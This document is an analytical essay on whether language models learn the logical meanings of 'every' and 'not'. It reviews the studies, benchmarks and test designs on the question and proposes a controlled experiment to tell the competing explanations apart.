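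An untrained language model may give roughly equal probabilities to all possible next words and still be more likely to learn some rules than others, because training adjusts parameters that affect many predictions at once. Experiments with trained networks suggest that they do favour some rules. DeBERTa, for example, applied the simple rule it had learned for negation to nouns absent from its training examples.

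The proof also conflates learning what "every" means with finding out whether every object is blue. Someone who has seen two blue objects and knows that a third exists should say that it is too early to tell whether all of them are blue. Failing to predict the third object's colour doesn't show that they misunderstand the word.

The argument would be stronger if it directly concerned the meaning of "every". Lists of up to 100 objects fit both "every object" and "every one of the first 100 objects", so a model can fit those examples without learning the ordinary meaning. The same is true of a child, who also hears "every" used of limited numbers of things. Both need some preference for simpler rules to learn the word. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their results would hold under other assumptions about learning, and that they have not examined ways to restrict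 the hypotheses a model considers.

Infinite domains do matter in mathematics, where "every number has a successor" is true of infinitely many numbers. But people understand that sentence by reasoning from rules, such as the rule that adding one to a number always gives another number, rather than by inspecting an infinite list. A test of whether a model understands "every" over an infinite domain should therefore examine the model's reasoning, which the proof does not address.

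### How a transformer could compute "every"

Asher and colleagues accept that neural networks can represent functions like the one for "every" to any desired precision. They dispute only that language models can learn these functions.

For finite lists, there is a simple way for a transformer to do it. Suppose that each object's vector contains a number that is 1 if the object is not blue and 0 if it is. An attention head that gives equal weight to every object will calculate the average of these numbers, which is the share of objects that are not blue. A later layer can then check the result:

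- "Every object is blue" is true if the share is 0.
- "Some object is blue" is true if the share is below 1.
- "Most objects are blue" is true if the share is below 1/2.
- "No object is blue" is true if the share is 1.

The method becomes harder to use as lists get longer. One red object among ten gives a share of 0.1, but one among 10,000 gives 0.0001, which the model might not distinguish from zero. An attention head that focuses on the non-blue objects would avoid this problem for "every", but not for "most". A model may therefore fail on long lists, but the cause would be limited precision rather than an inability to represent the meaning of "every".

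This shows only that a solution exists, not that next-token training finds it. The networks in the experiments Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reviewed learned to judge quantifiers, but from situations labelled true or false.

### Blue cars and blue hats

Asher and colleagues also report small tests that they say support their theory. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to answer questions about short passages, then described several objects and asked whether they were all a particular colour, such as blue. On examples with only two objects, BERT got all five right when the answer was "yes" and all five wrong when it was "no". RoBERTa got all nine "yes" examples right but only four of the 53 "no" examples.

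Both models seem to have answered "yes" almost regardless of the description. BERT failed on the shortest possible lists, and RoBERTa got only two of three "no" examples right with three objects and none with five or more. A theory about long lists doesn't explain these errors, because it sets no limit and would fit a first failure at any length. A bias towards "yes" from the training on questions explains them at least as well.

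The tests of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT date from January 2023, and Asher and colleagues call them anecdotal. ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for the fifteen hearts on it. GPT-3.5 was given a description of a blue beret, a pink bonnet and a blue baseball cap. Asked whether all the hats were blue, it correctly answered no but miscounted the blue hats, adding that there was only one. It then agreed that a beret is a hat and that this one was blue.

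Newer evidence suggests that language models can learn general rules from a few examples. According to the news site The Debrief, researchers at Brown University compared language models with people on learning logical rules, in a study for the February 2026 issue of the *Journal of Memory and Language*. GPT-4 and Gemma 7B were as accurate as people on rules of propositional logic, which combine statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". A learner that gave every possible rule equal weight could not have generalised like this. But propositional rules do not involve quantifiers, so the result is stronger evidence against the equal-weights assumption than for any claim about "every".

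### Learning logic from consistent sentences

The theoretical arguments do not settle how much word prediction teaches models about logical words in practice. In *Transferring Representations of Logical Connectives*, Traylor, Pavlick and Feiman (2021) studied this with an artificial language, so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world. They generated 500,000 logical formulas from symbols that stood for simple statements, joined by signs for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". They excluded self-contradictory formulas, such as "A and not A", to imitate people, who usually write things that could be true.

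The researchers pretrained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol in these formulas. They then trained the models on 100,000 labelled pairs to classify whether one formula entails another, and compared them with models trained without the pretraining. The table shows the best accuracy on new pairs, where chance is 50%.

| Model | No pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.7 | 70.4 |
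| Transformer | 64.0 | 70.5 |

Pretraining raised the transformer's score by 6.6 points and the LSTM's by 1.7. Pretrained LSTMs also tended to learn the task in fewer passes through the labelled examples. But LSTMs that predicted formulas more accurately were no better at judging entailment. All the models did badly on basic laws of logic, including the rule that A entails "not not A". A simpler model that ignores symbol order did better on these laws than the others, though it scored only 51.5% on the main test.

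This is weak evidence against next-token prediction, because the formulas may have contained very little information about meaning. The language had 30,000 symbols, all used about equally often. If the program chose each symbol independently, only about 1% of even the formulas with 28 symbols would repeat one. A formula with no repeated symbols can never contradict itself, so removing the contradictions would then have changed almost nothing.

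The formulas also did not meet the conditions of the 2022 proof, which depends on speakers who say several things about the same situation and choose them because they are true or informative. Traylor and colleagues' program chose formulas at random and only checked that each could be true in some situation. A better test would pretrain models on several descriptions of each situation and then check whether they had learned what the connectives mean.

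### Traces of "every" in models of English

In *AnaLog*, Ryb, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) looked for logical information in models trained on ordinary text. Their 24,000 test items are divided equally among "and", "or", conditionals and universal quantifiers. In one example, the premise is that every director is west of Patricia and James is a director. This entails that James is west of Patricia, but not that Patricia is west of James.

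Half the hypotheses use only words from the premise. The others replace names with descriptions like "some man" and reverse the relation, for example by changing "west" to "east", so a model cannot judge them by looking for repeated words. The correct answer is "entailment" for half the items of each type.

Ryb and colleagues gave each premise and hypothesis to four models without training them on the task. They then trained a simple classifier to predict entailment from the models' vectors. A control classifier of the same kind, trained on vectors from sentences with scrambled words, scored about 60%. Classifiers trained on the normal sentences scored about 20 points higher on average, so the models had encoded some information relevant to entailment.

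Part of this advantage may come from grammar. One hypothesis in eight was an ungrammatical jumble of words from the premise, labeled "not entailment". A classifier that detected only these, and answered "entailment" to everything else, would score 62.5%. In the scrambled control, every sentence was a jumble, so this clue was missing.

Of the four models, only GPT-2 had learned by next-token prediction. Its advantage over the control varied widely with the number of training examples (a standard deviation of about 21 points), so it is hard to say how much GPT-2 had learned. BERT and a close relative did best, usually by 15 to 40 points.

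AnaLog provides little evidence about negation. Ryb and colleagues used "not" only where an inference with "or" or a conditional required it, because models often use the word as a cue for "not entailment". AnaLog's items with "every" do go from general to specific, from all directors to James. But the second premise is that James is a director, so the inference requires no outside knowledge, whereas getting from "every dog" to "every poodle" requires knowing that poodles are dogs.

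## What would count as evidence of linguistic competence?

A classifier can find information about entailment in a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use that information to answer questions. Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because a model can fail a test of negation for reasons that have little to do with "not". Before drawing conclusions from either, we need some idea of what knowing a word like "not" involves and how much of that knowledge each kind of test can reveal.

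### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence when tired still knows English, and will probably understand the sentence on a second reading.

Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir. A model's probabilities follow strictly from its parameters and the text so far, so tiredness or distraction cannot explain its mistakes. Katzir argued that extra time does not help a model either, and that its mistakes therefore show a lack of competence.

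The point about time has not held up. PaLM did much better on the beagle questions when it wrote out its reasoning. More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. On its strictest measure of reliability, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with minimal reasoning and 44.7% with a lot of reasoning. The model's parameters were the same both times, so a wrong answer given immediately is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

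Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works fairly well for grammar, where the acceptable sentence is usually the more probable one, but less well for "not" and "few", because the probabilities also reflect what people bother to write. For these words, it seems better to treat both probabilities and answers only as evidence of competence. A model is competent with "not" to the extent that the word changes the model's predictions and answers as its meaning requires, including in unfamiliar sentences, and not through a shortcut that happens to give the right result.

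### Is entailment part of language or of reasoning?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides competence in another way. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use the language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and social skill. The division comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or logic problems, and some people who have lost nearly all their language can still do arithmetic and play chess.

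Mahowald and colleagues argue that next-word prediction lets a model master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. What this implies for negation depends on which kind of competence negation requires. Knowing where "any" and "ever" can appear is clearly formal competence. BLiMP, a large test of grammar, includes pairs like "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people.

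Formal competence also includes knowing what words mean and how they combine, so it covers the effect of "not" on a sentence. Logical reasoning counts as functional competence. Inferring "Ann does not own a dog" from "Ann does not own an animal" seems to require both, along with knowing that dogs are animals, which could be part of knowing the word "dog" or a fact about the world.

The line between formal and functional competence is hard to draw, as one of Mahowald and colleagues' own examples shows. Models are sensitive to the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax is better, they can have trouble inferring that the semantics is better. Mahowald and colleagues present this as a gap between the two kinds of competence. But they also classify sentence meaning as formal, and someone who cannot make that inference has missed what the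 sentence means.

Asher and colleagues object that the two kinds of competence cannot be separated, because reasoning depends on inferences from the meanings of words. A robot told to tighten every screw on a door has to infer that it must tighten each particular screw. The objection doesn't depend on their flawed proof that language models cannot learn "every". If a speaker agrees that every screw is tight but denies that a particular screw is tight, we would doubt that they know what "every" means.

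The objection is convincing for single steps that depend on one word, but less so for long arguments, where someone can know every word and still fail to follow the reasoning. It doesn't weaken the brain evidence, though that evidence doesn't show how models are organised. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats this as an open question and suggests that separating the two abilities may require new architectures or training methods.

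*Semantics and deep learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2023) points out that a theory of meaning also affects what researchers should test. If much of the meaning of "not" is its effect on entailment, one-step inferences test language as well as reasoning.

### What a difference in surprisal can show

Surprisal tests work best when a word requires some property of the context. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, give the reasoning behind them. If a word w can hardly occur unless the context C has property X, then:

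P(w | C) ≈ P(w | X, C) × P(X | C)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of two surprisals. If w is about equally likely in two contexts once X holds, the first surprisal cancels when we compare them. The remaining difference reflects the probability the model assigns to each context having the property.

For example, if "ever" has a surprisal of 4 bits after "No student has" and 10 bits after "Some student has", then under the model it is 1/64 as probable after the second phrase as after the first.

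This reasoning doesn't apply to "bird" after "A robin is not a", because the word can appear there in a true sentence. It also fails for stock phrases like "No one will ever". Wilcox and colleagues warn against relying on a single pair because a model can get one pair right without having learned the rule. Their sets typically contain 20 to 40 items that have the same structure but different words.

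Even a perfect result with "ever" would show only that a model recognises where the word can appear, not that it recognises downward entailment.

### Negation with a context, and a stricter retest

Gubelmann and Handschuh had found that most masked models took account of negation when given some context. They also checked whether the models were simply avoiding a word they had seen after "doesn't". When the second sentence in the test was about Cleopatra instead of the person in the first, the RoBERTa models repeated the activity from the first sentence about 86% of the time. The researchers concluded that the best model understood negation.

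*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) repeated part of the study and found problems with the comparison. The negative sentences said that someone "doesn't like to" do something, while the positive ones said that the person "tries to" do it "as often as possible". Some of the positive versions also included "really". Without that word, the larger RoBERTa repeated the activity in 44% of positive items and 27% of negative ones. With "really" added to both versions, the figures were 94% and 25%, so much of the apparent sensitivity to negation depended on "really".

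Some correct results were also uninformative. Given a prompt in which Maria is a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, RoBERTa predicted that she likes to "teach". The original test counted it as a success when the model didn't predict "pad" in the negative version, although it hadn't predicted "pad" in the positive version either.

Kletz and colleagues built a new test from sentences in which the model did repeat the activity. They then changed one or two words at a time:

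| First sentence | Second sentence | Should "smoke" remain a natural answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is happy to ___ | yes |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She is happy to ___ | no |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___ | no |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___ | yes |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is very happy to ___ | yes |

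The last two rows are controls. Because the researchers chose items in which the model always repeated the word, almost any change could make it repeat the word less often. The version with "very" shows how much of the drop comes from adding any word, and the version with two negations shows whether the model combines the sentences or just avoids the word whenever a negation appears.

Of the four models tested, only the larger RoBERTa came reasonably close to the expected pattern. The larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls. All four still ranked the forbidden word first in a significant number of items. Supplying a context therefore removes one possible explanation for failure, but a model must still pass controls like these before its success counts as understanding.

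### Asking the model directly

Asking a model directly whether it accepts an inference also tests whether it can understand the question and report the answer. Hu and Levy measured how much difference these extra demands make. In one task, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the model, in three different ways, which of the two words was more likely to come next. Other tasks involved predicting the last word of a sentence and choosing between sentences like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

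The six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three from the GPT-3 family, nearly always did better when the researchers used the models' probabilities directly than when they prompted the models for answers. The two methods agreed less when the task and its wording were further from ordinary word prediction. The models that did better than chance also judged grammar more accurately when the prompt included both sentences together.

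Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. This warning is sound for the early tests of negation, many of which used similar prompts. It may matter less for current chatbots, which are trained much more on answering questions. The study also covered only grammar and plausibility, not entailment.

ScoNe is the clearest example of such a disagreement for negation. InstructGPT often failed the inference questions when a single negation applied to the changed noun. But when She and colleagues gave it four solved examples and asked it to continue stories that depended on a negation, all its continuations made sense, excluding those on which the researchers disagreed. This is good evidence that the inference scores understated what the model could do with "not".

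The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the stories and the inference questions had different content. The researchers themselves also judged the stories, and there were only 74 sets. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to test the same facts about the same nouns in both formats.

Direct probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. Shortly before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its last models that had allowed this. Outside researchers studying the leading chatbots often have only the chatbots' answers to work with.

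### Rewordings and repeated tries

A single correct answer may be lucky, especially when there are only two options. Kelly and colleagues therefore gave each model 136 families of four closely related questions and tried every question six times. Their strictest score estimates the probability that a model would get all of 16 tries right, four on each question:

family score = product over the four questions of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

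Here c is the number of correct answers in six tries, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from n. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and misses the fourth once, its score for that family is one third, because five of the 15 possible choices of four tries avoid the mistake.

The requirement is strict, since a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 tries right only 44% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of individual tries and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct on 91.2% and had a family score of 63.0%.

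The pattern of errors helps to distinguish slips from missing knowledge. A model that lacked a rule should fail several questions in the same family, but among the 12 best models, most of the families with any errors had errors on only one of the four questions. But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models did so, which means small changes to a question can make it harder.

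The exam tests negation very little. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture do not have steam rising from them, but a wrong answer could easily come from miscounting, and visual mistakes accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail or false premise, which resembles overlooking a "not". The error rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

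Comparing answers across paraphrases would suit negation well. A set of paraphrases could include "Ann owns no animal", "Ann doesn't own any animals" and "There is no animal that Ann owns", each followed by the same question. Consistent answers would show that the model does not depend on one phrase, although the answers could all be wrong. The items would still need to include both valid and invalid inferences.

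### Do a model's probabilities respect entailment?

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) proposes combining probabilities with logical relations between sentences. The method first converts a word's probability into an estimate of whether the model treats the word as an acceptable continuation. It multiplies the word's odds by the effective number of plausible next words, so a word can count as acceptable even when it competes with dozens of others.

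They then check whether pairs of these estimates obey a logical rule. For negation, a word should be acceptable in exactly one of two sentences, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog". If the estimates are p and q, the probability that exactly one is acceptable is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A model passes a pair if this exceeds 0.5, its value when p and q are both 0.5. Twelve base models with up to 14 billion parameters passed only 16% to 23% of the pairs.

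The formula exceeds 0.5 only when one estimate is above one half and the other is below. If p is 0.9 and "not" reduces it to 0.6, the value is 0.42 and the pair fails, even though the odds have fallen from 9:1 to 1.5:1. The score is therefore a poor measure of directional sensitivity. A model that rated "dog" acceptable only after "not" would also pass.

The results also depend on the conversion. In the paper's example, "airplane" has a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The published formula turns these into roughly 0.23 and 0.002, so the pair would fail, but the paper gives 0.58 and 0.001, which would pass. Richardson and colleagues report that their overall findings were stable across conversion settings.

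The entailment test requires that if "dog" is acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a", "mammal" is too. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed on about 80% of such items and the 12-billion-parameter version on 45%. But a model that gives "dog" an estimate below one quarter passes regardless of its estimate for "mammal", so a small model can pass because it has learned little about dogs. And a model that predicts text well should give "dog" a higher estimate than "mammal", because people describe a Golden Retriever as a dog far more often than as a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

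Checking several predictions against one another is still useful, because a model can't satisfy the rules by getting one sentence right. Their set doesn't test downward inference, but such a test would be easy to add. If "mammal" is acceptable after "A spider is not a", then "dog" should be acceptable there too.

### Sentences unlike those in training

Correct answers are stronger evidence of competence when a model could not have learned them from similar sentences. Some constructions are rare enough to test this. Mahowald and colleagues describe evidence that models are somewhat sensitive to the grammar of phrases like "Surprising though I know it may be", although a search of 7 billion sentences found only 58 examples of the construction. Invented words provide a stronger test, because a model cannot have memorised sentences that contain them. BERT partly learned how to use a new word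 like "blick", but only after repeated examples.

A failure to generalise is harder to interpret, because several rules may fit the training examples. For example, DeBERTa usually got double negation wrong after She et al. trained it on sentences with at most one negation. When they trained it on MED instead, it scored 58.9% on double negation and at least 97% on single negation. However, MED includes some pairs in which two downward-entailing expressions cancel out, so the construction was not entirely new to the model.

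Researchers can withhold a construction from pretraining itself only if they control all of the training text. This rules out commercial models and nearly all open ones, whose training text almost certainly contains double negatives.

### Changing a model's internal state

Models can give identical answers for different reasons. She et al. describe two simple programs that would solve every item in ScoNe. One records separately whether each of the two negations applies to the noun, and the other only counts how many apply. Both reverse the inference if exactly one negation applies, so their test scores would always be identical.

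Changing a model's internal state could show whether it tracks each negation separately or only counts them. Suppose two negations apply to a noun, and a researcher changes the state so that the first no longer does. If the model kept a separate record for each negation, the researcher could change one and leave the other alone, but a model that only counted would have no separate records to change. The same method could also identify a model that counted every "not" in the sentence, including any that didn't apply to the noun.

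Interventions can show whether a model uses a piece of information, but they are easy to overinterpret, since the part a researcher changes may represent something other than the intended concept.

### How well should a model do to match people?

Portele, Boila and colleagues note in *Pragmatic reasoning in context* that people's immediate brain responses can favour "bird" after "A robin is not a", and that people seem to process negation more easily when the context makes it natural. People also make many mistakes on easy questions when they have time. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, without calculators or other aids, and 80.3% of the answers were correct. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 errors to the people rather than to the questions. For example, when asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

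People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. A perfect score is therefore too high a standard for human-level competence. People answered 90.8% of the questions kept in the exam correctly. If their errors were independent, a person would get all 16 tries right only about 21% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on particular questions, but people answered only one question from each family, so nobody knows how a person would score on the strictest measure.

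A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and instructions. A model that answers immediately is closer to people under time pressure, and one that reasons first to people with time to think. For inferences with "no" or "every", logic still determines the right answer, even if many people would get it wrong.

### An experiment to separate the four explanations

The inference from "no animal" to "no dog" would make a good test case, because specialists agree on the right answer. Researchers could train models from scratch on about 100 million words of ordinary English, plus generated text about invented kinds of pet. The text would state which kinds are more general, just as animals include dogs and cats. The models would differ in three ways:

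- **Objective:** half would learn by next-token prediction and half by predicting masked words, from the same text.
- **Data:** there would be two versions of the generated text, with equal numbers of sentences containing "no". In one, the next sentence would change the subject. In the other, it would continue about the same people and pets, so a model that ignored "no" would predict it badly.
- **Size:** each combination would have models with 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion parameters, trained several times from different random starting points.

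Half of the invented nouns would never appear in a negated sentence during training, and only these would appear in the test. With familiar words in their place, a pair of test items would look like this:

1. "Ann and Ben have at most one pet each, and one of them has a cat. Ann has an animal and Ben has a dog. The cat belongs to ___"
2. "Ann and Ben have at most one pet each, and one of them has a cat. Ann has no animal and Ben has no dog. The cat belongs to ___"

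The first answer is Ann, because Ben's only pet is a dog. The second is Ben, because someone with no animal has no cat. A model that ignored "no" would answer "Ann" both times. The names are equally natural endings, so the likely answer should also be the true one. The missing word comes last, so the masked models get no extra context. Swapping the names and the order of the clauses would prevent a model from succeeding by always choosing the person named second.

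Researchers would test the effect of format by asking "Does the cat belong to Ben?" and "Does the cat belong to Ann?" about the same passages. They would first train the models on yes-or-no questions about something unrelated, such as colours, with no negation, to teach them how to answer without teaching them the inference. They would score each format by the share of pairs with every answer right, and also report how much "no" shifted the odds between the names.

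About 100 adults would learn the invented nouns from a short list and take the same test, half of them with a time limit. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a pass, for example a score within the middle half of the untimed adults' scores.

Finally, the researchers would look for the part of each successful model's internal state that records the effect of "no". They would replace it with the corresponding part from a positive passage about different nouns, which should change the answer from Ben to Ann. A replacement from another negated passage should leave the answer unchanged. If a model passed the test but the researchers could not find such a part, it might have succeeded in some other way.

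| Explanation for failure | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Masked models pass and next-token models fail on the same text, at every size and in both formats | Next-token models pass |
| Data | Next-token models pass only when the text after "no" depends on it | Scores are the same with both texts |
| Size | Larger models pass and smaller ones fail on the same text | Scores stop rising well below the pass mark |
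| Test format | Models complete the passages correctly but fail the questions about them | Scores are similar in both formats |

More than one explanation could be right. If the better text helped only the largest models, for example, both data and size would matter, so the researchers should report results for every combination separately. Masked models usually predict only a fraction of the words in each passage, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers could compare the two objectives once after equal computation and again after equal numbers of predicted words.

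Success would be more informative than failure. If just one next-token model reliably passed on nouns it had never seen negated, and the intervention worked, this would show that the objective doesn't prevent a model from learning this inference. If all of them failed, a larger model, or one trained on different text, might still succeed. The case against the objective would then depend on whether the masked models had passed under the same conditions.
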